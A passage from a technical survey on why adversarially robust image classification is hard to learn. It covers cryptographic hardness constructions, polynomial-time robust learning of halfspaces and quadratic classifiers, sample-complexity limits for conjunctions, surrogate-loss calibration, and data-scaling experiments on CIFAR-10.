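Later in 2018, with Yin Tat Lee as an additional author, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the restriction to statistical queries with an assumption from cryptography. Their tool is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Degwekar and colleagues describe the resulting task with these two classes:

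$$D_0:\ (0,\ \text{pseudorandom bits}),\qquad D_1:\ (1,\ \text{random bits}).$$

The first bit of each input is its label, so a classifier that reads this bit has perfect standard accuracy. An adversary who may change one bit can set it to 0 on every input. The learner must then distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones, which no efficient algorithm can do because the pseudorandom generator is secure.

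A robust classifier nevertheless exists, because pseudorandom strings are rare. If the generator turns 100 bits into 200, it has at most $2^{100}$ outputs among the $2^{200}$ possible strings. The chance that a random string lies within ten bit changes of an output is at most about one in 50 trillion. A classifier can ignore the first bit and check whether any output lies within five changes of the input. It is therefore almost never wrong, even if the adversary changes five bits, but it may have to try all $2^{100}$ seeds.

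#### What the trapdoor adds

With an ordinary pseudorandom generator, no efficient program can run the robust classifier, so the task is an example of the second cause in the opening table. In the fourth cause, the classifier is easy to run but hard to find. To give an example of this, the construction needs a trapdoor, which is a secret key that makes pseudorandom strings easy to recognise.

Bubeck and colleagues use the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works modulo $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The output starts with a square modulo $N$, given in full. The generator then repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square modulo $N$, and records only whether each root is odd (1) or even (0).

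With $p=7$ and $q=11$, $N$ is 77. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and only 9 is also a square modulo 77. The next root is 25, because $25^2=625$ leaves remainder 9, and the root after that is 16. The output is the number 4 followed by the bits 1, 1, 0.

Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can take the same roots and check the bits. A long random string almost always fails this check. Nobody knows how to predict the bits efficiently without the factors when $N$ is hundreds of digits long. The proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo $N$ without the factors.

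The trapdoor thus gives a fast classifier with $p$ and $q$ written into it. Learning a robust classifier takes only on the order of as many examples as the key's length, again by the theorem on lists, so the only obstacle is the computation needed to find the key.

#### A trade-off for efficient learners only

Let $f$ be any classifier that an efficient learner produces for this task, and suppose the classes are equally common. Let $p_0$ be the probability that $f$ answers "$D_0$" when the first bit is 0, and $p_1$ the same probability when it is 1. Neither depends noticeably on whether the remaining bits are random, since otherwise $f$ would break the generator. The standard accuracy of $f$ is therefore $\tfrac12p_0+\tfrac12(1-p_1)$. If the adversary always flips the first bit, the accuracy becomes $\tfrac12p_1+\tfrac12(1-p_0)$. The two expressions add up to 1, which gives, up to a negligible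 error,

$$\text{standard accuracy}+\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;1 .$$

A classifier that reads the first bit has 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. One that always gives the same answer has 50% of each. A learner with unlimited computing time, or one that is given the factors, can bring both close to 100%. An efficient learner without the factors therefore faces a severe trade-off between standard and robust accuracy, even though a single classifier can do well on both.

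This is an extreme form of both puzzles, and it does not occur on CIFAR-10. In the 2019 table, the adversarially trained network's two accuracies sum to 133%. Efficient training clearly produces some robustness on photographs. At most, a milder computational obstacle could explain the rest of the gap.

### The repair with error-correcting codes

Bubeck and colleagues claimed that their task has an efficient classifier that withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs, but Degwekar and colleagues found that this is not known to be true. The trapdoor lets the classifier recognise an undamaged pseudorandom string but not repair a damaged one, so the classifier has to test every string within the allowed distance. For a string of 1,000 bits, this means about 500,000 tests if the adversary changes two bits, 8 trillion for five, and more than $10^{23}$ for ten. The classifier is therefore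 efficient only for a constant number of changes. If the adversary damages the number that the generator gives in full, whether the factors help at all is a long-standing open question in computational number theory.

Their repair uses an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover the message after many changes. They also replace the generator with a pseudorandom function $F_k$. This function assigns a bit to every string $x$, and without the key $k$ its values look like coin tosses. The new classes are

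$$D_0:\ \big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))\big),\qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

The robust classifier ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to obtain $x$ and one more bit, and checks whether that bit equals $F_k(x)$. If the encoded string has $m$ bits, the classifier withstands any $m/8$ changes. An efficient learner does no better than chance once the adversary erases the first bit, because each input contains a new $x$ for which the learner cannot predict $F_k(x)$.

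The construction also needs a weaker assumption than the quadratic residuosity assumption. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Degwekar and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal assumption in cryptography.

This task is still artificial in that ordinary learning is easy only because the designer put the label in the first bit. Without that bit, nobody could learn the task efficiently even if there were no adversary. The hidden-subspace task and the Blum–Blum–Shub task have the same weakness.

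### A task without an added label

Degwekar and colleagues remove this weakness with a task based on learning parity with noise. Class 0 consists of bit strings of length $8n$ that satisfy certain parity checks, each requiring the bits at a set of positions to add up to an even number. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. Flipping makes the sum odd for any check that covers an odd number of positions, so one such check is enough to classify all unaltered inputs.

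A learner can find the checks from examples by Gaussian elimination. It can also learn to produce new examples of both classes, which no efficient learner can do in the task based on $F_k$. But a check found this way typically covers about half of all positions. After a few random bit changes, its sum is as likely to be odd as even, so it no longer carries information about the class.

The robust classifier uses $n$ special checks that the designer hid in the task, each covering about $\sqrt n/3$ positions. With $n=3{,}600$, each string has 28,800 bits and each special check covers 19 of them. Each bit almost certainly belongs to at most 19 special checks, so an adversary who changes 60 bits affects at most 1,140 of the 3,600. At least 2,460 special checks still indicate the right class, so a majority vote is correct.

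The task relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell completely random strings apart from strings in a random code of this kind that have had a few random bits changed. If this is true, an efficient learner cannot find the special checks. The adversary can then reduce every efficiently learned classifier to chance accuracy by flipping a small number of bits at random, without any search or knowledge of the classifier.

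Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural than the others, because cryptographers studied how to recognise noisy codewords long before anyone connected the problem with robust classification. They give a similar construction for numbers modulo a large $q$, where the adversary may change every coordinate slightly, as in the usual attacks on images. In both versions, the efficient classifier tolerates smaller changes than a classifier with unlimited computation could. For strings of 28,800 bits, it tolerates about 60 changed bits, while an inefficient classifier could tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the bits.

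### Classifiers that exist but take too long to run

Raising the noise in the parity task to a constant fraction of the bits probably leaves no efficient classifier. Degwekar and colleagues prove this under the stronger assumption that the noisy strings look random even to someone who has had unlimited time to study the code and has kept a short summary of it.

Another of their examples needs no cryptographic assumption. It replaces $F_k$ with the unpredictable function $g$ from Nakkiran's second construction and again adds an error-correcting code, but generating the data then also requires computing $g$. A one-way function $f$ that maps strings one-to-one onto strings of the same length avoids this problem. The designer picks $x$ at random and publishes $f(x)$, encoded together with a bit that is easy to compute from $x$ but hard to compute from $f(x)$. The examples are then fast to generate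 but hard to classify robustly.

| Task | Basis of the hardness result | Changes that an efficient robust classifier withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | Proved, for SQ algorithms only | Euclidean distance up to about $\sqrt{\log d}$ |
| Blum–Blum–Shub generator | Quadratic residuosity assumption | A constant number of bits |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | One-way functions exist | $m/8$ of $m$ bits |
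| Parity checks, low noise | Learning parity with noise is hard | About $\sqrt n$ of $8n$ bits |
| Unpredictable function $g$ with a code | Proved | No such classifier exists |

### From hard tasks back to cryptography

All these tasks are built from cryptographic tools. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse, that any task that is hard to learn robustly in their sense yields a cryptographic tool. Specifically, one-way functions exist if some classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs from each class under every allowed change, but an efficient adversary can alter the inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60% of the time.

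In the proof, the altered inputs made from class 0 and those made from class 1 must have very different distributions, because the robust classifier tells them apart. But no efficient algorithm can do so. By a standard theorem in cryptography, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function, provided that an efficient program can generate samples from both. Intuitively, the program can easily produce an altered input from a class label and some random bits, but recovering the label from the altered input is hard.

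Some tasks would provide a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. To send a bit $b$, the sender generates a fresh example of class $b$ and uses $P$ to alter it, and the recipient decrypts the bit with the robust classifier. The sender must be able to generate fresh examples, and the recipient must be able to create a task together with its robust classifier. Both are possible for the parity task, but neither might be possible for a task that arises in nature.

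Degwekar and colleagues say they would be very surprised if public-key cryptography, or even one-way functions, arose from natural tasks such as classifying images. They suggest optimistically that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, there may be an efficient algorithm for finding it that researchers have not yet discovered.

#### Does the inference hold?

Degwekar and colleagues point out that the converse depends on a strong definition of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary must defeat every efficiently learned classifier without access to the classifier it is attacking. Real attacks such as PGD, however, adapt to the network they attack. If the adversary may query the classifier, Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether one-way functions follow. They can still construct an adversary that defeats all classifiers running within a given time $T$, but its running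 time grows with $T$, which is not enough for cryptography. Image classification could therefore be hard in this weaker sense without producing any cryptographic tool.

The theorem also covers only tasks where efficient learners fail almost completely. It would not apply to a task where they reach 74% robust accuracy when 95% is possible, and the results on CIFAR-10 look more like this than like chance-level accuracy.

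The converse also assumes a procedure for drawing random tasks that are hard on average, as cryptography needs. A family of tasks might contain hard members without any efficient way to generate them. For a similar reason, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes cryptographic assumptions as stronger than necessary for showing that learning is hard. It derives limits on efficient learning from NP-hardness, which concerns worst cases, once the number of examples is also taken into account. These results are about ordinary learning, but they weaken the inference that a task is easy to learn because it involves no cryptography.

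A simple rule can still be hard to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* reports that, under assumptions used for public-key encryption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions that depend on only order $\log n$ of their $n$ input bits. With a million input bits, such a function might use only 20 or so. Cryptographers chose the hard functions and input distributions in that proof, so it does not show that natural tasks are hard. But it does mean that a task's apparent simplicity is weak evidence that the task contains no cryptography.

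If human vision is robust, then a robust classifier exists that a brain can run quickly. But human robustness does not show how much computation it takes to find such a classifier, because evolution may have done much of that computation before any individual starts to learn.

The optimistic reading is a plausible objection to the extreme claim that efficient learners can get no robustness from photographs, a claim that experiments already contradict. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that limits on computation reduce a network's robust accuracy.

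### Attackers with limited computing time

Robust error assumes an adversary who finds a damaging change whenever one exists. Real attackers have limited computing time too, and Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) prove in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this limit sometimes helps the defender.

The construction starts with any task whose classifier is accurate but vulnerable to changes in a small number of coordinates. Each input receives a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce but that anyone can verify with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the same answer as the old one, and otherwise it rejects the input. To make it give a wrong answer, an attacker must alter the original input and forge a signature for the result. An attacker with unlimited time can do this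 by trying all possible signatures, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot.

The learner must be able to verify signatures using only the examples, so Garg and colleagues generate a new key pair for each input and attach the public key to that input. Because an attacker could replace an unprotected public key with its own, Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it requires more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

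A classifier cannot always reject suspicious inputs, for instance when a car has to react to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues give another example in which the classifier must always choose one of two labels. Its error is almost zero against polynomial-time attackers and about one half against attackers with unlimited computation. They also prove a converse, that if the inputs are easy to generate and computationally limited attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, then some problems in NP are hard on average.

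This protection does not exist in every setting. Garg and colleagues cite a theorem by Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody showing that polynomial-time attackers can find adversarial examples when an input's coordinates are independent and the attacker may change a small share of them. Attackers' limited computing time therefore does not help the defender in that setting. Whether it helps for photographs is an open question. A network's accuracy against PGD may exceed its true robust accuracy partly because some damaging changes are very hard to find. If all attackers face the same difficulty, some of this apparent robustness is useful in practice.

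#### One attack against every defender

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit the computing power of both the attacker and the defender, and ask when one attack can defeat every defender of a given size. In their model, the attacker may submit any inputs, not only small changes to natural ones, and the defender may flag suspicious inputs. An attack is transferable only if every defender of that size errs often on its inputs and flags them about as often as natural ones.

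One example uses public-key encryption. A natural input consists of a public key, a bit $y$, and an encryption of $y$ under that key. Its label is $y$, so reading the visible bit gives perfect accuracy on natural inputs. The attacker submits an input of the same form but chooses the visible bit independently of the encrypted bit, and the encrypted bit determines the label. Without the secret key, the defender can do no better than guess the label and cannot tell that the two bits may disagree. The visible bit plays the same role as the added label in the earlier constructions.

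Their main theorem concerns classification tasks that are easy enough to learn. If one side can use circuits of size about $S$ and the other only circuits smaller than about $\sqrt S$, then the side with the larger circuits has a transferable attack, a defence that withstands every attacker limited to the smaller circuits, or both. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few small circuits, so a circuit of size about $S$ can carry it out.

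The converse of Degwekar and colleagues assumes a universal adversary. This result shows that the assumption is unnecessary in the model of Gluch and colleagues, because if the larger side has no defence, it has an attack that defeats every smaller defender. However, the result does not produce one-way functions, and its guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of its inputs, and a defender flags them at a rate within 2 percentage points of the natural rate. The alternative is a defence against which every smaller attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of its inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.

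The theorem relies on each input having only one correct label, because the defence treats disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of error. This fails when several answers can be right, as in generating text. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task with several right answers that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the larger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. A defender who does extra computation after seeing the attacker's inputs can still withstand the attack, but no fixed model trained with the same resources can.

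## Which ordinary classes can be learned robustly in polynomial time

The cryptographic tasks are hard to learn robustly because their designers hid something in them. Robust learning can also be hard for classes that nobody designed to be hard, but it isn't for linear classifiers, the simplest of these classes.

### Linear classifiers on separable data

A linear classifier, or halfspace, outputs the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. Suppose the adversary may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$. The lowest score the adversary can cause is

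$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $q=1$, and the worst change moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, as in the Gaussian model. The learner therefore does not have to search for the worst alteration. If some halfspace classifies the whole training set robustly, the learner can find one by solving the inequalities

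$$y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\sum_j u_j\ge1,\qquad -u_j\le w_j\le u_j,$$

where $u_j$ stands in for $|w_j|$ and the 1 only fixes the scale of $w$. This is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. For 50,000 images of 3,072 colour values in two classes, it has 6,144 unknowns and 56,144 inequalities. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, prove that this kind of convex program learns halfspaces with no loss of robustness.

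*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a wide range of perturbation sets. The sets need not be convex, because a halfspace that is right on a set of points is also right on all their weighted averages. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, which maintains a region containing a solution and tests its centre. If the centre misclassifies some altered input $z$, every solution $w'$ satisfies $y\langle w',z\rangle>0$, and this inequality rules out at least half of the region. The learner needs only an attack that always finds a misclassified alteration when one exists. For halfspaces, such an attack is available whenever a program can efficiently separate outside points from the perturbation set.

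The sample complexity of learning halfspaces robustly is also polynomial. When the allowed perturbations form a norm ball, order $d/\alpha^2$ examples are enough to make the robust error on the training set fall within $\alpha$ of the true robust error, simultaneously for every halfspace in $d$ dimensions. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the halfspace with the lowest robust training error, is therefore enough to learn a robust halfspace.

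### Noisy labels

If some labels are wrong, no halfspace fits the training set, and the learner has to minimise the number of robust errors, which is not a convex function of $w$. How hard this is depends on the kind of noise.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues first consider random noise, which flips each label independently with probability $\eta<\tfrac12$. They replace the error count with a convex loss. Let $s=y\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_q=1$, so that $s$ is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on the side of the given label. The loss is

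$$\phi(s)=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)(1-s/\varepsilon) & \text{if } s\le\varepsilon,\\ \lambda(1-s/\varepsilon) & \text{if } s>\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ slightly above $\eta$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which handles noise badly. With 10% noise, the average hinge loss at an input falls from 1 on the boundary to 0.2 at distance $\varepsilon$ on the correct side, but rises again to 0.4 at distance $3\varepsilon$, because the flipped labels penalise large distances. With $\lambda=0.1$ the average is 0.9 on the boundary, 0.18 at distance $\varepsilon$, and 0.18 at every greater distance.

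The guarantee holds when all inputs lie in the unit ball and are more than $\varepsilon$ from the true halfspace's boundary. The learned halfspace then has a robust error of at most $\eta+\alpha$ against perturbations of size up to any fixed fraction of $\varepsilon$, such as 90%. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $1/\alpha$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-2\eta)$.

Arbitrary noise, which theorists call agnostic, is much harder. Even without an adversary, no efficient algorithm can reliably do slightly better than chance with halfspaces in this setting, under standard assumptions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relax the goal. If the best halfspace has robust error $R^*$ at radius $\varepsilon$, the learner must output a halfspace with robust error at most $1.1R^*+\alpha$ at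 radius $0.9\varepsilon$. For inputs in the unit ball of the same norm, their algorithm has these costs:

| Norm of the perturbation | Training examples | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_p$ with fixed $p\ge2$ | order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)^2$ | $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $d/\alpha$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | order $\log d/(\alpha\varepsilon)^2$ | $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $1/\alpha$ |

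The algorithm relies on an online learner, a method that updates after each mistake and makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence that some halfspace classifies with margin $\varepsilon$. The algorithm starts with an empty list of examples. In each round it fits a halfspace to the list, picks at random a training example that this halfspace misclassifies under attack, and adds it to the list. A pick is safe if the best halfspace classifies that example correctly under attack. If the current halfspace has more than $1.1R^*$ robust errors, at least one in eleven of them is a safe pick. After about $M$ safe picks in a row the learner can make no more mistakes, so the algorithm restarts until it gets such a run, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $M$. For fixed $p$, $M$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\ell_\infty$ it is of order $\log d/\varepsilon^2$, so the number of attempts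 is a power of $d$ with an exponent of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that the $\ell_\infty$ running time is close to unavoidable for proper learners. If approximate versions of a standard logic problem take exponential time, no proper learner achieves $1.5R^*+\alpha$ at a radius slightly below $\varepsilon$ in a running time whose exponent of $d$ grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon^2$. For images with colour values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,000. Ignoring constants, $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ then has about 3,500 digits, although the number of examples needed is modest.

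However, this hardness comes from arbitrary label noise, which is at least as much of an obstacle to ordinary learning, and not from the robustness requirement. The exponent $1/\varepsilon^2$ shrinks as the adversary gets stronger, because fewer halfspaces then do well and the learner has a weaker benchmark to match. The bound also doesn't cover improper learners, whose exact complexity *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) lists as an open problem.

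### When the inputs follow a known kind of distribution

Assumptions about the inputs make arbitrary noise easier to handle. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, assume that the inputs have mean zero, unit variance in every direction, light tails and a density whose logarithm is concave. Gaussian inputs are the standard example. They measure robustness by boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. Robust error is at most standard error plus boundary volume.

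For a halfspace through the origin and Gaussian inputs, the boundary volume is about $0.8\,\varepsilon$. But the best known agnostic learner fits a polynomial of degree about $1/\alpha^2$ and outputs its sign instead of a halfspace, and this sign can be fragile. For example, with 100 coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the halfspace has a boundary volume of 0.8%, while the sign of the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{100}$ has a boundary volume of 55% because it changes whenever a single coordinate crosses zero.

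Lange and Vasilyan repair this in three steps:

1. They fit the polynomial under convex constraints that limit how often random noise changes its predictions.
2. They cut the space into four slabs and turn the polynomial into a yes-or-no rule with a different threshold in each.
3. They change the label of any point whose label random noise would usually change.

The learned classifier has a standard error within order $\alpha$ of the best halfspace's and a boundary volume of order $\varepsilon+\alpha$. The algorithm needs about $d^{1/\alpha^2}$ examples and steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces takes about as long in the SQ model, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time. For $\alpha=0.1$ the exponent is around 100, so the algorithm is too slow to use in practice.

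A proper learner would not need the repair, because every halfspace has a small boundary volume under these distributions. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives a proper learner that runs in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\alpha$, but the standard error of the halfspace it returns may be a constant multiple of the best possible.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, by Jane Lange, Cassandra Marcussen and Arsen Vasilyan, goes beyond halfspaces to all classifiers whose boundary volume is at most $K\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$. For Gaussian inputs, $K$ is a constant for Euclidean balls, of order $\sqrt{\log m}$ for intersections of $m$ halfspaces, and of order $d^{1/4}$ for convex sets. The algorithm's standard error is within $\alpha$ of the best classifier in this family, its boundary volume is of order $K\varepsilon$, and its running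 time is

$$d^{\,\tilde O\left(K^2/\alpha^2+K^4\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4\right)},$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. When $K\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\alpha$, the second term is no larger than the first, and the time again nearly matches the SQ lower bound for ordinary learning.

The earlier smoothing step fails for this family. If the positive class is a band much thinner than $\varepsilon$, smoothing at the scale of $\varepsilon$ erases it. The obvious alternative is to penalise the polynomial for varying within a ball around each input, but measuring that variation is NP-hard. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan instead learn a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with one extra coordinate $a$ and the convex constraint

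$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2\le\partial_a Q(x,a).$$

Suppose $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Along the straight path from $(x,\varepsilon)$ to $(z,0)$, the first argument of $Q$ moves no further than the second falls, so under the constraint $Q$ cannot rise. Hence $Q(z,0)\le Q(x,\varepsilon)$, and similarly $Q(z,0)\ge Q(x,-\varepsilon)$. The algorithm can therefore use $Q(x,\varepsilon)-Q(x,-\varepsilon)$ to bound how much $Q(z,0)$ varies over the ball without searching it. The full algorithm allows small violations of the constraint and smooths $Q$ afterwards.

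For Gaussian inputs, every robust function therefore has a robust approximation that a program can compute in the stated time. Without any assumption on the inputs, learning this family can take exponentially many examples.

### Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier outputs the sign of a polynomial of degree two. On separable data, ordinary learning is again a linear program, because the polynomial's value at a given input is linear in its coefficients. With an adversary, the set of solutions is still convex, as in the staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues, but the learner now has to maximise a quadratic function over a cube instead of comparing three points.

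That problem is NP-hard because it includes the maximum cut problem as a special case. If the quadratic part is a sum of $-z_iz_j$ over the linked pairs in a network, and each $z_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, then maximising it means splitting the network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

Awasthi and colleagues solve the problem approximately. Their algorithm replaces each number $z_i$ with a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, which makes the maximisation convex, and then turns the vectors back into numbers by a random projection. The resulting change is at least as damaging as any that stays within $\varepsilon$, but some of its coordinates may exceed $\varepsilon$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$, because the largest of $d$ Gaussian variables is about that many standard deviations from zero. As a result, if some quadratic classifier has no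 robust error at radius $\varepsilon$, the learner finds one with robust error at most $\alpha$ at a radius smaller by that factor. For $d=3{,}072$, the factor is about 2.8 times an unspecified constant.

Under standard complexity assumptions, a polynomial-time proper learner must lose a factor that grows at least as fast as some small power of $\log d$. If it must lose nothing, it cannot achieve even a robust error of, say, 20%. The hardness of checking robustness does not imply this by itself, because a constant classifier is robust on a single point. Awasthi and colleagues therefore construct on the order of $d^2$ labelled points that force any robust quadratic classifier to be close to a given polynomial, so learning such a classifier would solve the hard maximisation problem.

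Unlike the result for agnostic halfspaces, this one clearly shows robustness making a familiar class computationally harder to learn. The class can be learned in polynomial time without robustness, a perfectly robust classifier exists, and polynomially many examples are enough. The hardness applies to worst-case distributions, and the theorem does not rule out improper learners.

### Conjunctions: a shortage of examples

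*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves as its main result that an even simpler class, monotone conjunctions, can require more than polynomially many examples to learn robustly. A monotone conjunction labels a string of $n$ bits positive if all the bits at certain positions are 1. The inputs are uniformly random, and the adversary may flip $\rho$ bits. Polynomially many examples are enough if $\rho$ is at most of order $\log n$, but not if $\rho$ grows faster, however much computing time the learner has.

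Suppose the target is one of two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no positions in common, and let $\rho=20$. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability $2^{-40}$, so a million examples will almost certainly all be negative and give no information about which conjunction is the target. But 56% of strings have at least 20 ones among the 40 positions of a given conjunction, and the adversary can satisfy that conjunction by setting the rest to 1. The two conjunctions then disagree, so any classifier's robust error, averaged over the two possible targets, is at least 28%.

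This argument scores the classifier against the true label of the *altered* input. By this measure, a classifier that labels every input negative is wrong on 56% of inputs. Scored against the original label, as in the VC bounds, the same classifier has a robust error of $2^{-40}$, so the result does not contradict those bounds. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) strengthens the result by showing that the number of examples must grow exponentially with $\rho$ for conjunctions and every class that contains them, including linear classifiers.

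This convention makes robust learning impossible for almost every class if nothing is assumed about the inputs, even when the adversary can flip only one bit. For example, if the first two bits always agree in the data, the learner cannot tell from any sample which one determines the label, and the adversary can flip one so that they differ.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues prove a separate theorem about computation time that holds under both conventions. They start from any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, repeat each input bit $2k+1$ times and append the label. An ordinary learner can read the label, but an adversary who can flip $k$ bits can corrupt it without changing the majority in any block. The construction needs no cryptography, but the task is again artificial because it relies on an added label.

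### Convex losses that lead to the wrong classifier

Minimising robust errors directly is hard, so in practice learners minimise a convex surrogate loss instead. The surrogate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning roughly that minimising it also minimises the robust error. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves that for linear models no convex surrogate is calibrated for every distribution.

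To see why, consider a single input at signed distance $s$ from the boundary. The classifier can be robustly correct on it only if $|s|>\varepsilon$. If both labels are equally likely, the average loss is $\tfrac12\phi(s)+\tfrac12\phi(-s)$. This function is convex and symmetric, so $s=0$ minimises it, even though the classifier is least robust there.

Adversarial training has the same defect. Suppose that every input is the point $(1,0)$, its label is positive with probability 0.55, and an adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon=0.25$. The learner has unlimited data and chooses a weight vector of length 1. Minimising the worst-case logistic loss puts the boundary about 0.23 from the input, which is close enough for the adversary to move the input across it.

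| Distance from the boundary | Average worst-case logistic loss | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (the minimum) | 0.8195 | 45% | 100% |
| 0.26 | 0.8196 | 45% | 45% |
| 1.00 | 0.8886 | 45% | 45% |

A difference of about 0.0001 in the loss corresponds to a difference of 55 points in robust error. Standard error does not get worse, because it depends only on which side of the boundary the input lies. The example is therefore relevant to puzzle A, the difficulty of obtaining robust accuracy, but not to the drop in standard accuracy.

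*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) proves that worst-case convex losses fail in the same way for a class of neural networks, and suggests that this may help explain why robust accuracy is so far below standard accuracy in practice. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that convex losses fail even under a weaker definition of calibration, and even when the learner can use any measurable function.

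No single convex loss works for all distributions, but these theorems are compatible with the convex loss of Montasser, Goel and colleagues, which is designed for one known noise rate and assumes that a robust halfspace exists. The failure in the example also depends on nearly balanced labels. If the label were positive with probability 0.95, the same training would push the boundary as far away as possible. Most photographs have an obvious label, so I expect this bias to explain only a small part of the low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

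Calibrated losses exist, but they are not convex, so training may get stuck. A convex loss avoids this computational difficulty, but minimizing it exactly can give the wrong classifier, a bias that no amount of data removes. Someone who varied only the size of the training set would see robust accuracy level off and might blame a conflict between robustness and accuracy in the population.

### Classes that no program can learn robustly

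Some classes cannot be learned robustly by any program that eventually stops, even without a polynomial time limit. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) constructs such classes, which a program can still learn in the ordinary sense and an idealised learner can learn robustly. The result holds even though a program can decide which alterations the adversary is allowed to make.

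A program may be unable to compute the robust loss, since checking infinitely many alterations may never end. But Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner show that a computable robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to learn robustly. For some classes, a program can compute the robust loss of every classifier and learn the class in the ordinary sense, yet no program can carry out RERM on every sample. Theorems that rely on RERM, such as those on Montasser's voting learner, give no working algorithm for such a class. When the inputs are digital images and the network's weights have finite precision, a program can in principle try every alteration and every setting of the weights, so the only obstacle is time.

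## What more data and more computation do for image classifiers

The theorems don't establish how many photographs a robust classifier needs or how much computing time it takes to learn from them. Experimenters have studied both questions by training networks on fractions of the usual data sets, adding photographs or artificial images, and using larger networks or longer training. Most of their results are for CIFAR-10 and an adversary who can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The results below use this setting unless otherwise noted.

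### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with every class equally represented and each subset containing all the smaller ones. SVHN is especially useful because it has more than 600,000 training images. They used 20 PGD steps for training on MNIST, 10 for training on the other two datasets, and 20 for all tests. For each subset and each test value of $\varepsilon$, they recorded the highest accuracy any of their networks reached, regardless of network size or training attack strength.

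On all three data sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy. These curves support the claim that robust accuracy requires a lot of data, but they do not explain the drop in standard accuracy, because the two curves usually describe different networks. The best standard accuracy usually came from a network with ordinary training, and the best robust accuracy from one trained against the strongest attack.

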